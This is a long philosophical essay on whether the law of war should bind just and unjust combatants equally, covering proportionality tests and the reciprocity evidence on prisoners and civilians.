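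Haque argues that a soldier on B's side who never targets civilians will wrongly kill fewer people than one who decides case by case, even if he sometimes spares a person he could rightly have killed. He reasons that few civilians are liable, that it is hard to tell which ones are, and that fear and hatred distort a soldier's judgment. A's soldiers typically wrong whomever they kill. But Haque follows Lazar in thinking that it is worse to kill an innocent civilian than an innocent soldier, partly because civilians are less able to defend themselves, so the law can still help A's soldiers commit lesser wrongs.

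This help does not clear them of blame. In *Instrumental Authority and Its Challenges*, Parry and Viehoff give the example of a lifeguard who sees three swimmers drowning. If she had not skipped a training session, she would know where a hidden sandbank is and could save them all. She can save two by following the directions of an old man on the beach. She ought to follow his directions, but she still wrongs the third swimmer and is liable to pay compensation. Likewise, a pilot from A who follows the law may be doing the best he can, given his mistaken beliefs, and still wrong the people he kills.

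Haque also thinks that morality protects more people than the law. In his view, merely belonging to an army does not make someone morally liable to be killed, even if the army is fighting an unjust war. The person must take a direct part in the fighting or have a continuing combat role. B's soldiers should therefore spare someone whose job is obviously not combat, such as an army cook, even though IHL allows them to attack him.

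Lefkowitz (2020), in *The Law of War and Its Relationship to the Morality of War*, groups Haque with McMahan because both defend the present law by arguing that soldiers will generally act better if they follow it. Haque goes further and concludes that soldiers on both sides are morally bound by the law.

Parry and Viehoff dispute that conclusion because Haque compares only two options, obeying the law and relying on one's own judgment. They imagine an ambulance driver who gets too excited when driving fast. He drives more safely if he follows a radio controller's directions than if he relies on his own judgment. He would be safer still if he listened to soothing music on headphones, but then he couldn't hear the controller. They think he should put on the headphones, so he has no duty to obey the controller. By the same reasoning, the law binds a soldier only if following it is better than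 any other method he could realistically use.

Such methods may exist. B's soldiers could spare civilians except when one is clearly liable. Finlay (2019), in *Justification and Legitimacy at War*, suggests that political leaders could design a rule for a particular war, specifying which categories of people their forces may attack. A soldier from A who suspects that his side is in the wrong might do the least wrong under a different rule, which lets him attack a few civilians if the only alternative is to attack a much larger number of enemy soldiers. Parry and Viehoff think it would be very surprising if soldiers in such different moral positions all did best under the same rule. If they do best under different rules, Haque has not explained why the law should be symmetric.

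Haque could reply, much as Lazar does to McMahan, that a soldier who looks for exceptions is still judging liability in every case. The reply is stronger if few civilians are liable, as Haque believes, than if whole groups are, such as workers in arms factories. It is also weaker in the case of A's soldier, who only has to tell soldiers from civilians and compare their numbers.

Even if Haque is wrong about the law's authority, the law may be worth having. If the ambulance driver is too lazy to put on his headphones but will listen to the controller, the controller should keep talking. Similarly, a law that soldiers have no strict duty to obey can be justified if they would behave worse without it. Parry and Viehoff also suggest a way to restore symmetry. If B's restraint towards A's civilians makes A more likely to spare B's civilians, a public rule that covers both armies gives each the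 same kind of reason to follow it.

### Why the three accounts agree for now

The original figures for L were based on the assumption that B's soldiers could tell who was liable. Suppose instead that 250 of the 650 people they killed as liable were not liable.

| | Total deaths | Not liable | Liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule S | 800 | 500 | 300 |
| Rule L, no mistakes | 1,000 | 350 | 650 |
| Rule L, with mistakes | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

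L now leads to more deaths in total and more deaths among people who are not liable, so no value of *w* can make it the better rule. McMahan would choose S because L no longer spares the innocent. Haque would choose S for soldiers who make mistakes this often, because they would do less wrong by following it. Dill and Shue already preferred S. All of them can therefore support a rule like the present one without agreeing about its purpose.

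Fewer than 250 mistakes would produce this agreement. Equal numbers of people who are not liable die under the two rules when B's soldiers make 150 mistakes, which is about 23 per cent of 650. Above that rate, even someone who gives no weight to the deaths of liable people should prefer S. Someone who gives those deaths some weight should switch to S at a lower rate.

If B's soldiers got better at judging liability, these views would no longer agree. If the soldiers were wrong in only 5 per cent of cases, about 383 people who were not liable would die under L, compared with 500 under S. McMahan would then have a strong reason to prefer L, while anyone who wanted the fewest deaths would still prefer S. Dill and Shue would probably still prefer S too, since better information would not make a man's wounds proportionate to his fault, and L would still remove protection from some civilians. Haque's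 account might support different rules for different soldiers, because a unit with excellent intelligence could do better under L while a frightened infantry platoon did better under S.

### Would better institutions close the gap?

Soldiers also need to know which side has a just cause, and Dill and Shue doubt that a court like the one McMahan proposes could settle this for them. They expect that the International Court of Justice would rule only years after a war began. Even if a ruling came quickly, soldiers would be more likely to believe their own government, which influences what they learn and can punish them if they refuse to fight. Dill and Shue attribute this problem to the present international system, so different institutions could in principle remove it. But they think fitting harm to individual liability is impossible in any war.

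Dill went further in *Should International Law Ensure the Moral Acceptability of War?* (2013), arguing that many wars force a state to choose without knowing who is right, and that people's rights are at stake whatever it does. Suppose B's government hears that militias are massacring a minority across the border in A, and that A's army is moving towards the area. If B sends troops, they will kill conscripts who may have been on their way to stop the massacre. If B waits, thousands of people may die. The documents that would reveal A's intentions may stay secret for 20 years, and a court asked to rule that week would have no better evidence than B has.

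Dill concludes that the law should not favour one side in advance and has to differ from morality in what it requires of soldiers. If she is right, some of the difference between law and morality would remain under better institutions, because even a much better court would face some of these choices. McMahan can accept part of this, since he claims only that a court could substantially reduce soldiers' uncertainty.

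Dill's argument, like Kalmanovitz's argument from uncertainty, doesn't cover clear cases such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. A court that ruled only on clear cases would still narrow the gap, if it could identify them in time.

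## Can an attack be judged proportionate without judging the cause?

The arguments for rule S, the present symmetric rule, depend on both armies being able to obey it. Both can obey the ban on targeting civilians, since A's crew can aim at soldiers as easily as B's crew can. Proportionality is harder to apply to both, because each crew has to compare the 4 civilians it will kill with what the attack achieves. If the invasion is wrong, it isn't obvious that A's crew achieves anything that could count in favor of the attack.

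### The legal test

Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to weigh the expected harm to civilians and their property against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Harm to the 12 soldiers on the bridge isn't counted in this comparison. The law bans weapons that cause soldiers unnecessary suffering, but it sets no proportionality limit on killing them.

The words "expected" and "anticipated" mean that a commander has to judge the attack on the information available beforehand. If a school bus drives onto the bridge seconds before the bombs land, its passengers' deaths don't make the attack unlawful. The advantage has to be military, and "concrete and direct" excludes vague or distant gains, such as the hope that the enemy will lose heart.

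Suppose the bridge carries 300 tonnes of ammunition a day, the next crossing is 60 kilometres away and repairs would take nine days. A planner can estimate how much losing the bridge would weaken the troops at the front, count the people who live nearby and ask whether a night attack or a smaller bomb would kill fewer of them. None of this depends on who started the war. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but its army's field manual uses almost the same test.

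In *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, McMahan says that proportionality depends on the harm an attack will prevent, not on a comparison of the two sides' losses, and that past deaths are only evidence of that harm. He therefore thinks critics were mistaken to call Israel's invasions of Gaza in 2008–09 and 2014 disproportionate on the grounds that far more Palestinian civilians died than rockets from Gaza had previously killed in Israel.

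No treaty specifies how many deaths are excessive, and the answer depends partly on who interprets the rule. *Military Necessity and the Cultures of Military Law* (David Luban, 2013) describes two professional cultures. Military lawyers start from the needs of war and treat legal limits as adjustments to them, while humanitarian lawyers start from human dignity and rights. Two lawyers could therefore agree on every fact about the bridge and still disagree about whether 4 deaths were too many.

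The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the ICC, makes it a war crime to launch an attack knowing that it will cause "clearly excessive" civilian harm, a harder standard to breach. McMahan wrote that nobody had yet faced a serious prosecution for violating either version of the rule. That is less true since the ICC issued warrants for two Russian commanders in 2024, though a warrant is only a first step.

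### Why an aggressor's advantage may count for nothing

McMahan disputes Walzer's view that an aggressor can keep every rule. He argues that an aggressor cannot keep a proportionality rule that makes moral sense, because military advantage is only a means and is worth no more than the end it serves. McMahan (2016), in *Proportionality and Necessity in Jus in Bello*, compares the aggressor to a man who murders his rich uncle. The inheritance is good for the nephew, but nobody would weigh it against the uncle's death. Likewise, a military advantage for the Nazis was good for them but bad for the world, so it could not make up for killing civilians.

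The philosopher Thomas Hurka reached a similar conclusion in *Proportionality in the Morality of War* (2005) by asking which of a war's benefits can justify killing. A war may end a recession, speed up scientific research or please soldiers who are tired of training, but he points out that none of these benefits could make an otherwise disproportionate war proportionate. He concludes that only benefits that belong to a war's just causes count, and he distinguishes two kinds of just cause. A "sufficient" cause, such as resisting aggression, can justify going to war by itself, while a "contributing" cause counts only once there is a sufficient one. For example, Hurka thinks that the Taliban's repression of Afghan women would not have justified a war on its own, but that the improvement in women's lives counted in the war's favour once the Taliban's sheltering of terrorists had provided a sufficient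 cause.

A single attack then gets its value mainly from helping to achieve those causes. Hurka also counts reductions in an army's own casualties and costs, since a state need not sacrifice hundreds of soldiers to save a few enemy civilians. But these reductions count because they lessen what it takes to achieve a just cause, so an army without one can't count them. Hurka accepts what he calls the "radical implication" that no act by soldiers without a just cause can be proportionate.

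A rough formula shows what the legal test leaves out. Let *p* be the amount by which an attack raises a side's chance of victory, *V* the number of innocent lives that victory would save, and *c* the number of civilians the attack kills. Let *k* be the number of lives an attack must save for each one it takes. An attack is morally proportionate only if

*p* × *V* ≥ *k* × *c*.

McMahan thinks *k* must be well above 1, because killing an innocent person is worse than failing to save one. In one example he sets it at 5. Suppose that destroying either bridge raises the attacker's chance of victory by one percentage point, and that a conquest by A would kill 10,000 innocent people. B's crew then saves 100 lives on average, and with *k* at 5 it needs to save only 20 to justify killing 4 civilians. For A's crew, *V* is minus 10,000, so its attack adds, on average, 100 wrongful deaths to those of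 the 4 civilians and 12 soldiers it kills at the bridge.

The figures are invented, and real wars also protect things like political freedom, which McMahan agrees are very hard to compare with lives. But no figure for A's crew would change the result as long as *V* is negative. McMahan accepts that if an unjust combatant destroyed a tank, the attack would be disproportionate even if its only side effect was a slight bruise to one civilian.

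He allows a few exceptions. If some of B's soldiers were on their way to massacre a village in A, A's crew could prevent a wrong by bombing them, and that benefit would count.

### Does a single attack need the same justification as a war?

Walzer's defenders could say that proportionality means one thing for a war and another for an attack. McMahan finds this odd. Suppose A carries out 500 attacks that each kill 4 civilians. If every attack was proportionate, it is hard to see how the 2,000 deaths together could be disproportionate, yet the traditional theory says an unjust war as a whole cannot be proportionate.

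The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one difference between the two judgments. We judge a whole war by comparing it with not fighting at all, but a pilot can only choose whether to carry out his own attack. McMahan also mentions the philosopher Patrick Tomlin, who showed that every act in a war can be proportionate even though the war as a whole is not, if the army inflicts more harm than victory requires. Neither point helps justify the attack by A's crew, because its pilots could still leave the bridge alone, and that would have been better.

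A defender of symmetric law therefore needs another interpretation of the test. It should hold both crews to the same standard and preferably distinguish a war to stop genocide from a war over a few islands.

### Military advantage as a unit of its own

Military advantage might be measurable without considering what the war is about. A chess player knows that a queen is worth more than a rook without knowing the prize, and a staff officer can similarly say that a bridge matters more than a truck. Dill and Shue give this idea a legal basis in the St Petersburg assumption, under which the only legitimate object in war is to weaken the enemy's forces.

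This lets the officer rank targets, but proportionality also requires judging how much civilian harm each target can justify. A chess player can know what a queen is worth without knowing how many spectators may be killed to capture it. McMahan imagines one scale for civilian harm and another for military advantage, with each point on one matched to a point on the other. Better intelligence or software could place an attack more accurately on each scale, but it couldn't determine how the scales should be matched.

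Besides treating both crews alike, the matched scales treat every war alike, which McMahan, following Hurka, regards as a serious defect. Suppose an attack would have raised Britain's chance of winning the Falklands War by one per cent but killed too many civilians to be justified. The matched scales would then also forbid an attack that killed as many civilians and raised the Allies' chance of winning the Second World War by one per cent, which is clearly the wrong result.

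Under the formula, raising B's chance of victory by one percentage point justifies up to 20 civilian deaths if victory would save 10,000 lives. If B were defending some thinly populated islands and victory would save only 500 lives, the same increase would save an average of 5 lives and justify at most one civilian death. A fixed limit of ten deaths per percentage point would be too strict in the larger war and too lenient in the smaller one.

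McMahan also considers measuring the benefit in lives, by counting only the harm that an attack immediately prevents. If a missile launcher next to a family's house is about to fire, either army could compare the people the missile would kill with the family. This works well enough for launchers but not for bridges, because the ammunition crossing the bridge may not reach a gun for days. Both crews' attacks would therefore be disproportionate, including B's. McMahan thinks this measure isn't neutral either, because it counts the lives of A's soldiers as a benefit but leaves out that those soldiers will go on killing people who are defending themselves.

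### Supposing that the cause were just

Shue reads the laws of war as conditions on a party already justified in fighting. That suggests A's crew should ask whether 4 deaths would be proportionate if A's cause *were* just.

Rodin thinks an aggressor cannot comply with the rule at all, because it has no good to set against the civilian deaths. Shue thinks it can, because the rule concerns military advantage, which A's crew can estimate as well as B's. Shue is right about Article 51, which doesn't mention the cause. Rodin's argument is stronger on morality, because passing a test that assumes a just cause doesn't give the aggressor one. The disagreement is more awkward for Shue than it would be for McMahan, because Shue thinks the best laws of war are the morality of war. He therefore has to explain why a comparison that assumes something false should have any moral weight for A's crew.

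The conditional test also requires a choice of which cause to suppose. If it is the one a government claims, a government that exaggerates its cause is allowed to kill more civilians. Suppose A's government falsely says that it invaded to prevent a genocide of 100,000 people. An attack that raises its chance of victory by one percentage point would count as saving 1,000 lives, and A's crew could kill 200 civilians. B's crew, whose government truthfully says that it is saving 10,000 people, could kill only 20 for the same increase in its chance of victory.

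A better version counts the good effects that the soldiers could most reasonably expect. McMahan considers this for the early part of the Iraq War, when American soldiers might reasonably have thought they were preventing the use of weapons of mass destruction. They could have weighed that benefit against the civilian deaths they expected to cause, even though the weapons didn't exist. But he thinks the test fails when the mistake is moral. If an army fights to exterminate a people it considers unworthy of life, its belief cannot be reasonable, so there is no good to weigh against the deaths of the bystanders it kills.

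The reasonable-belief test distinguishes between large and small aims, but it favours soldiers whose governments successfully deceive them. It also brings arguments about the war back into decisions about individual attacks. We could avoid that by supposing the same cause for everyone, such as repelling an invasion of average size, but the test would then have a single exchange rate for all wars, as the matched scales do.

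It is also unclear whether thinking about the cause would make soldiers more careful. Hurka fears that a test based on the cause might make wars more destructive, because both sides often believe they are in the right. In 2016 McMahan gave a similar reason for keeping military advantage as the measure: people may be less inhibited about harming the innocent when they think they are serving justice. In the later chapter he suggests that weighing deaths against an imagined just cause might restrain soldiers at least as well. Neither offers evidence about actual soldiers.

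### A fixed ceiling

The law could set a limit on civilian deaths for each type of target, say 5 for a supply bridge, instead of weighing the deaths against the military advantage. This would be entirely neutral between the two sides. It would also avoid McMahan's charge of incoherence, because a limit doesn't imply that anything makes up for the deaths, just as a speed limit doesn't imply that arriving early is worth a certain number of accidents.

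A ceiling, like a single exchange rate, doesn't adjust to the size of the aim. In the larger war, it would forbid B from destroying the bridge if 12 civilians would die, though up to 20 deaths could be justified. In the smaller war, it would allow 5 deaths where only one was justified. Lawmakers could set a higher ceiling for wars with more at stake, but someone would then have to judge the cause.

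A ceiling on civilian deaths per attack also ignores differences between targets of the same type. One bridge may carry half an army's fuel, and another may be a spare that the army hardly uses. Nor does the ceiling limit the number of attacks, so A could carry out its 500 attacks and kill 2,000 civilians without ever exceeding it. Commanders might also come to treat the number as an allowance and stop looking for ways to kill fewer people.

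### Choosing the least harmful attack

The most modest reply is to drop the question of whether the deaths are worth it and require only that soldiers kill no more civilians than they need to. Article 57(3) of the Protocol already imposes a duty of this kind. If an army can choose between several targets that offer a similar advantage, it must attack the one likely to endanger civilians least.

McMahan accepts that such a duty binds even unjust combatants. If A's crew can destroy the bridge as surely by night as by day, and fewer people will die at night, then it ought to attack at night if it attacks at all. This duty applies equally whether the war's aims are large, small or wicked, and applying it doesn't require weighing deaths against military advantage.

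The duty to choose the less harmful attack is meant to avoid weighing benefits against harms, but it does so only when the options are equally effective. Suppose a day attack has a 90 per cent chance of destroying the bridge and kills 4 people, while a night attack has a 70 per cent chance and kills one. The crew must decide whether raising the chance of success by 20 percentage points justifies 3 more deaths. In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka explains that comparing alternatives means asking whether the additional benefits justify the additional harms.

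In the larger war, the day attack saves an average of 20 more lives (0.2 × 0.01 × 10,000). B's crew must save at least 15 to justify causing 3 more deaths, so it may attack by day. In the smaller war, the day attack saves an average of only one more life, so the crew should wait for night. For A's crew, the greater chance of success is itself a bad effect. McMahan therefore thinks an unjust combatant cannot coherently weigh success against civilian lives, and that his duty applies only where the extra harm would be gratuitous.

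The comparative duty also sets no upper limit on harm. If the only way to destroy the bridge would kill 400 people in the flats beside it, the duty permits the attack because no other attack would do less harm. We could count leaving the bridge alone as an alternative, but then we would have to ask what destroying it is worth.

### Can the cause affect how the dead are counted?

The cause can also affect how much the civilian deaths count, so keeping it out of the other side of the comparison isn't enough. Some writers on Vietnam held that guerrillas who hid among peasants bore most of the responsibility for the peasants' deaths. Hurka considers the extreme version of this view, on which another person's wrongful choice removes all our responsibility for the harm that follows from it. Since it is wrong to resist a just war, the side with the just cause would then be responsible for none of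 the resulting deaths, and proportionality would restrict only its enemy. Hurka rejects this version but cannot settle how far a milder one should go.

The law avoids the problem by counting every civilian in full. The Protocol forbids both sides to use civilians as shields, but a violation by one side doesn't release the other from its duties. If A parks tanks beside a school, B must still count the children when judging whether an attack would be proportionate.

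### What the legal test can measure

McMahan thinks his argument leaves the law in a "quandary", because the proportionality test gives unjust combatants only the illusion of guidance, but enforcing the morally correct rule would mean punishing most of them simply for fighting. In 2016 he concluded that keeping the present test was probably the least bad option. In the later chapter he suggests that the law may eventually have to declare participation in an unjust war illegal, though not punishable.

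The present test can still compare attacks within the same war. McMahan grants that it is worse, at least in one way, to sacrifice innocent people for a trivial military benefit than for a large one. If A's crew killed 100 civilians to destroy a single tank, that would be a more serious wrong than killing 4 to cut a supply line, although neither would be justified.

A court can also use the test to identify attacks that would be excessive whatever the cause. If the two invented wars were the only kinds of just war, killing more than 20 people for one percentage point would always be disproportionate, so a court could rightly condemn such an attack without asking who started the war. Killing between 2 and 20 people would be justified for B in the larger war but not in the smaller one, and never for A. The legal test cannot distinguish these cases. A limit of "clearly excessive" harm therefore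 makes sense, because it reserves punishment for attacks that hardly any cause could justify.

A war to stop a genocide might save a million people, and the formula would then allow 2,000 civilian deaths for the same percentage point. A court that never wanted to condemn a justified attack would have to allow that many in every war. If it chose a lower limit, it would sometimes condemn soldiers who were morally justified. A conviction under the test can therefore be fairly good evidence that an attack was wrong, at least when the harm is extreme, but an acquittal is much weaker evidence that it was right. When a court finds that A's crew did not cause excessive harm, it has compared 4 deaths with nine days without ammunition, without considering what the ammunition was for.

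## Does reciprocity make armies obey the laws of war?

Lauterpacht's claim that one-sided rules are impossible assumes reciprocity, as does much of the practical case for equal law. On this view, each side restrains itself because the other does, or because it hopes the other will. But armies may also spare prisoners because their officers insist on it, because foreign governments are watching, or because killing prisoners doesn't help them win. If these are the main reasons, unequal law might do less damage than its critics expect.

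### Restraint as a repeated game

Game theorists model reciprocity with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, although both would be better off if neither did. Suppose armies A and B take prisoners in every battle, and each must decide whether to feed and guard them or kill them. The payoffs below are invented, and A's comes first.

| | B spares prisoners | B kills prisoners |
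|---|---|---|
| A spares prisoners | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A kills prisoners | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A gets more by killing its prisoners whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if B spares its prisoners, and 1 instead of 0 if B kills them. The same is true for B. If there is only one battle, both armies kill their prisoners and get 1 each, though each would get 3 if both spared them.

A long war changes this because B can respond in the next battle. Say B threatens to spare prisoners until A kills some, and then to kill prisoners for the rest of the war. Let δ be the weight A gives to the next battle compared with the present one. It is low if the war will probably end soon or if A's commanders care little about the future. If A always spares its prisoners, it gets 3 in every battle, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it kills them now, it gets 5 today and 1 in every later battle, which is worth 5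 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good for A when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5.

At a weight of 0.6, restraint is worth 7.5 and killing 6.5. At 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and killing about 5.7.

The threat works only because B's treatment of A's prisoners depends on A's *conduct*. A law could instead let B kill A's prisoners however A behaves, because A is the aggressor. If B uses that permission, A gets 0 in each battle by sparing B's prisoners and 1 by killing them, so A kills B's prisoners. A can't change who started the war, so a penalty for starting it gives A no reason to treat prisoners better.

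Both mutual restraint and mutual violation can be stable. If each army expects the other to kill prisoners, neither gains by being the only one to spare them. James Morrow, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, argues in draft chapters for IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), a New York University seminar, that treaties help armies settle on restraint by creating a "common conjecture", a shared expectation about how everyone will act. Defining a violation also helps, and can matter as much as the threat of retaliation. The Hague treaty of 1899 banned projectiles that spread poison gas. When Germany first used gas against the British and French at Ypres in 1915, it released the gas from cylinders and claimed to have broken no rule. Britain and France then used cylinders too, and in February 1916 France became the first to break the ban on gas shells.

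### Violations that nobody ordered

Permanent retaliation works badly when soldiers disobey orders or bombs hit the wrong building. Morrow uses "noise" to mean the difficulty of judging what the other side is really doing. If some of A's soldiers shoot prisoners, B has to guess whether A's government wanted this or failed to prevent it.

Even rare lapses can end restraint. If each army has a 5 per cent chance in any battle of committing a violation that nobody ordered, the chance that neither commits one in ten battles is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If each government had threatened to retaliate for ever after a violation, both would probably have stopped protecting prisoners by the end of the tenth battle, even though both wanted to protect them.

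A milder threat is to retaliate for a few battles and then return to restraint. A gains 2 by killing prisoners once (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in each battle in which both sides kill them (1 instead of 3). One battle of retaliation isn't enough unless A cares about the next battle as much as this one. Two are enough if δ + δ² is at least 1, which requires a δ of at least about 0.62. So forgiveness prevents endless retaliation after a mistake, but it deters only an enemy who cares more about the future. Morrow describes the same trade-off, in which a large response can start a spiral of retaliation that neither side wanted, while an enemy that meets no response learns that it needn't control its troops.

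Soldiers in combat face a different problem, because two men who meet on a battlefield will probably never meet again. Neither can punish the other later, so each acts on what he expects now. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a soldier who sees an enemy waving a white flag loses 1 point if he shoots, through guilt or in some other way, and 10 if he trusts a false surrender. He will shoot once he thinks the chance of a trick is above 10 per cent. In the Pacific during the Second World War, Japanese soldiers sometimes used white flags to lure Americans into the open. Americans responded by ignoring white flags, more to protect themselves than to punish anyone, and men who honestly tried to surrender were killed.

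Morrow's model therefore predicts that some rules will work better than others. Commanders usually decide whether to use chemical weapons, so the enemy can fairly treat a gas attack as policy. But any soldier with a rifle can rob or kill a civilian, often without witnesses. Fear of retaliation also restrains him less, because he is in little personal danger if the enemy mistreats civilians elsewhere.

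### The record of wars between states

Morrow tested these ideas first in an article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), and then in a book that includes the chapter *Patterns of Compliance with the Laws of War during the Twentieth Century* (2014). His data cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. Each case is one state's conduct toward one enemy on one of nine issues. One case, for example, is France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War. The other issues include chemical and biological weapons, aerial bombing, the wounded, civilians and conduct at sea. Morrow and his assistants took their standards from the treaties and judged each state's record over the whole war instead of listing atrocities. They left out enemies that never fought each other. To avoid counting one policy twice, they combined forces under a single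 command, such as the British and the Portuguese troops who served under them.

In the 2007 article, democracies that had ratified a treaty were more likely to keep it, while ratification made no difference to how other states behaved. Reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified. Compliance was lower on issues where individual soldiers had more opportunity to break the rules. States generally kept the treaties on chemical weapons and broke the limits on targeting civilians, and their record on prisoners varied widely.

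In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's book, the law professor Adam Chilton reports Morrow's finding that ratification by both sides made restraint more likely, but also made retaliation more likely once restraint had failed. We should expect this if treaties work through reciprocity, and it means that reciprocity can also spread atrocities.

The timing of violations also fits the theory, which predicts that a state that gains by breaking a rule will break it on the first day, because waiting wastes the advantage. If both sides keep the rule early in the war, the theory predicts that the side close to victory is more likely to break it first, because a beaten enemy has little time left to retaliate. This corresponds to a lower δ for the winning side in the prisoner game. Chilton reports that Morrow's evidence supports both predictions.

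Germany's treatment of prisoners in the Second World War is the most striking example. About 100,000 captured soldiers from the Western powers died in German camps, or 4 per cent of those held, compared with more than 3 million Soviet prisoners, or 57 per cent. Morrow argues that Germany treated the two groups differently because it and the Western powers had both ratified the relevant treaties and expected each other to keep them, while the Soviet Union had not ratified them and gave no sign that it would comply.

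Reciprocity can hardly be the whole explanation. The German high command ordered its troops to shoot captured political officers before the invasion of the Soviet Union, so the order wasn't retaliation for anything the Red Army had done. Morrow considers cultural explanations for the treatment of prisoners and rejects them in favour of reciprocity. The two explanations are hard to separate in this case, because a government that regards an enemy as subhuman may also expect no restraint from it.

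The evidence on civilians is much less encouraging. Valentino, Huth and Croco (2006), in *Covenants Without the Sword*, analysed all wars between states from 1900 to 2003 and found no evidence that states that had signed the Hague or Geneva Conventions intentionally killed fewer civilians than states that had not. They found no effect even among democracies, or in wars where both sides had signed. Differences of religion or ethnicity didn't explain the killing either. Their data better fitted the explanation that armies kill enemy civilians when they expect this to help them win.

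This conflicts with Morrow's findings less than it seems to, because he looked at nine issues together, and civilians are among the groups that the law protected worst in his data. The two results suggest that reciprocity protects prisoners more than civilians. In the dispute about equal law, the evidence for reciprocity is therefore strongest where B is thinking of punishing A's airmen, and weakest on the civilian immunity that McMahan and Shue both want to keep for everyone.

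Neither result settles whether treaties cause restraint. States that already intend to spare prisoners are more likely to ratify a treaty about them, so they might have behaved well without it. Morrow partly accepts this, since he treats ratification as a signal of what a state plans to do. Two armies may also behave alike without imitating each other, because a long siege, a shortage of food or old hatred between their peoples could make both crueller at once.

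### The law's ban on tit-for-tat

In the model, B protects its captured soldiers by threatening to kill A's. The law forbids B to carry out that threat, because the Geneva Conventions ban reprisals against the people they protect. The political scientist Bryan Peeler, in the Lieber Institute's *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (2025), traces the attitude behind this ban to the founders of the Red Cross, who feared that making care for the wounded depend on the enemy's behaviour would corrupt the law's moral purpose. The Lieber Code, by contrast, defended restraint partly by the benefits each side could expect from the other.

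The ban on reprisals means that an army must keep obeying the rules even after its enemy breaks them. Whether both armies have the same rules is a separate question. A law could be equal but conditional, letting either army kill prisoners once the other had done so. It could also be unequal but unconditional, giving the armies different rules that each must obey whatever the other does.

Peeler borrows a distinction from Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, to explain why reciprocity has survived the ban. *Specific* reciprocity is tit-for-tat, in which one side complies because the other does. *Diffuse* reciprocity is the expectation that good conduct will bring benefits over time, perhaps from someone other than the enemy. The law rejects the specific kind, but a government that treats prisoners well may still hope for respect and support from its allies and better treatment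 of its own soldiers. Ukraine, for example, presents its treatment of Russian prisoners as proof of its commitment to international norms and says it expects the same in return.

Governments have also cited reciprocity as a reason not to accept new rules. Peeler notes that the United States and Britain objected to giving irregular fighters prisoner-of-war status under the 1977 Protocols without a guarantee that the fighters would reciprocate. He also thinks the worst violations often happen when one side decides its enemy doesn't deserve any recognition.

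Diffuse reciprocity is probably closer to how governments think, but it is much harder to test. If respect from allies or neutral states counts as a return for good conduct, so can almost any other benefit a government hopes for. Diffuse reciprocity also gives less support to equal law. In tit-for-tat, A must have something to gain from B. Under diffuse reciprocity, third parties could in principle reward A for sparing prisoners even if the law gave A's soldiers fewer rights.

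An army may also carry out retaliation when it no longer serves any purpose. On 15 August 1945, after hearing the emperor announce the surrender, Japanese officers at Fukuoka took 17 captured American airmen out of the city and beheaded them. They acted under a 1942 law that punished air raids on Japan with death or at least ten years in prison. One of the officers, Colonel Yoshinao Sato, later testified that the law was supposed to prevent more raids by frightening American mothers. The killings could not prevent any raids, because the war was already over.

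### What the public expects of soldiers

Voters are one of the third parties who might reward restraint. In *The Laws of War and Public Opinion*, Chilton used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion pressures governments to comply with the laws of war. He found qualified support for the idea that democracies may comply when they expect reciprocity. An experiment can vary one fact at a time, which researchers can't do with real wars, but it measures what people say about an imaginary war.

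A larger experiment in 2019 asked 6,258 people in the United States, Britain and France about an armed opposition group fighting a foreign government. Respondents read that one side's forces were either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight. On a scale from 0 to 1, British respondents' average approval of the opposition group was 0.55 if it followed the law and 0.33 if it did not. The effect was smallest for French respondents' approval of the government, which was 0.52 if it followed the law and 0.43 if it did not. Support for sending troops was low either way. In Britain, 16 per cent would send them to help a government that obeyed the law, and 12 per cent to help one that broke it.

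A violation by one side did not make respondents significantly more tolerant of violations by the other. Their view of the rules seems closer to the law, which binds each side whatever the other does, than to the prisoner game, in which each side's compliance depends on the other's. In a smaller American follow-up with 549 people in 2024, compliance somewhat surprisingly mattered more to respondents who had read that important American interests were at stake.

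Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino studied a question closer to the dispute about moral equality in *Just War and Unjust Soldiers* (2019). They gave Americans news stories about two invented countries, Eastland and Westria. In some versions Eastland attacked without provocation, and in others it counter-attacked after Westria had seized its territory and oil fields. The sample was 750 people, according to Stanford News' *In a war perceived as just, many Americans excuse soldiers*.

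Respondents judged soldiers in the unjust war less ethical than soldiers in the just war who fought in exactly the same way, and many wanted those on the unjust side punished harshly just for taking part. These views are closer to the revisionists' than to Walzer's, but respondents went much further than the revisionists. When Eastland's soldiers massacred women and children, 43 per cent of respondents wanted no punishment if Eastland's war was just, compared with 18.5 per cent if it was unjust. McMahan notes in *Extremism and Confusion in American Views about the Ethics of War* that respondents also departed from his own view by tending not to accept duress as an excuse for fighting in an unjust war.

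Sagan and Valentino conclude that writing revisionist principles into law would reinforce the dangerous intuition that soldiers with a just cause may kill civilians. Their result supports one step in McMahan's argument for equal law, because people do seem to think a just cause permits more than any revisionist intends. If the publics on both sides believe their own cause is just, both will tend to excuse their own soldiers.

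This survey is limited evidence of how soldiers behave in battle, because the respondents were not soldiers under orders and said whom they would punish, not what they would do themselves. *On Reciprocity and Practical Morality*, Walzer's reply (2019), suggests that questions asking people to treat others as they would like to be treated might reveal more support for moral equality, for instance on the treatment of prisoners. Another comment, *The Condemnation-Absolution Syndrome* (2019), questions whether the findings are valid and how far they generalise. The survey also leaves open whether equal law corrects the intuition. Its respondents already live under equal law, and 43 per cent of them would have let the massacre go unpunished.

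### Discipline, advantage and reputation

An army may restrain its soldiers for its own sake. Morrow quotes an account of an American commander in Iraq, identified as Pittard, who limited the force his men could use on civilians partly because he feared losing control of them. An officer with that worry has a reason to enforce the rules whatever the enemy does. But enforcement is burdensome, since somebody has to watch the soldiers and they are often reluctant to report one another. In Morrow's model, a government monitors its soldiers only if the burden is small enough. The wish to protect its own captured soldiers could be one reason to accept that burden, so discipline and reciprocity aren't always competing explanations.

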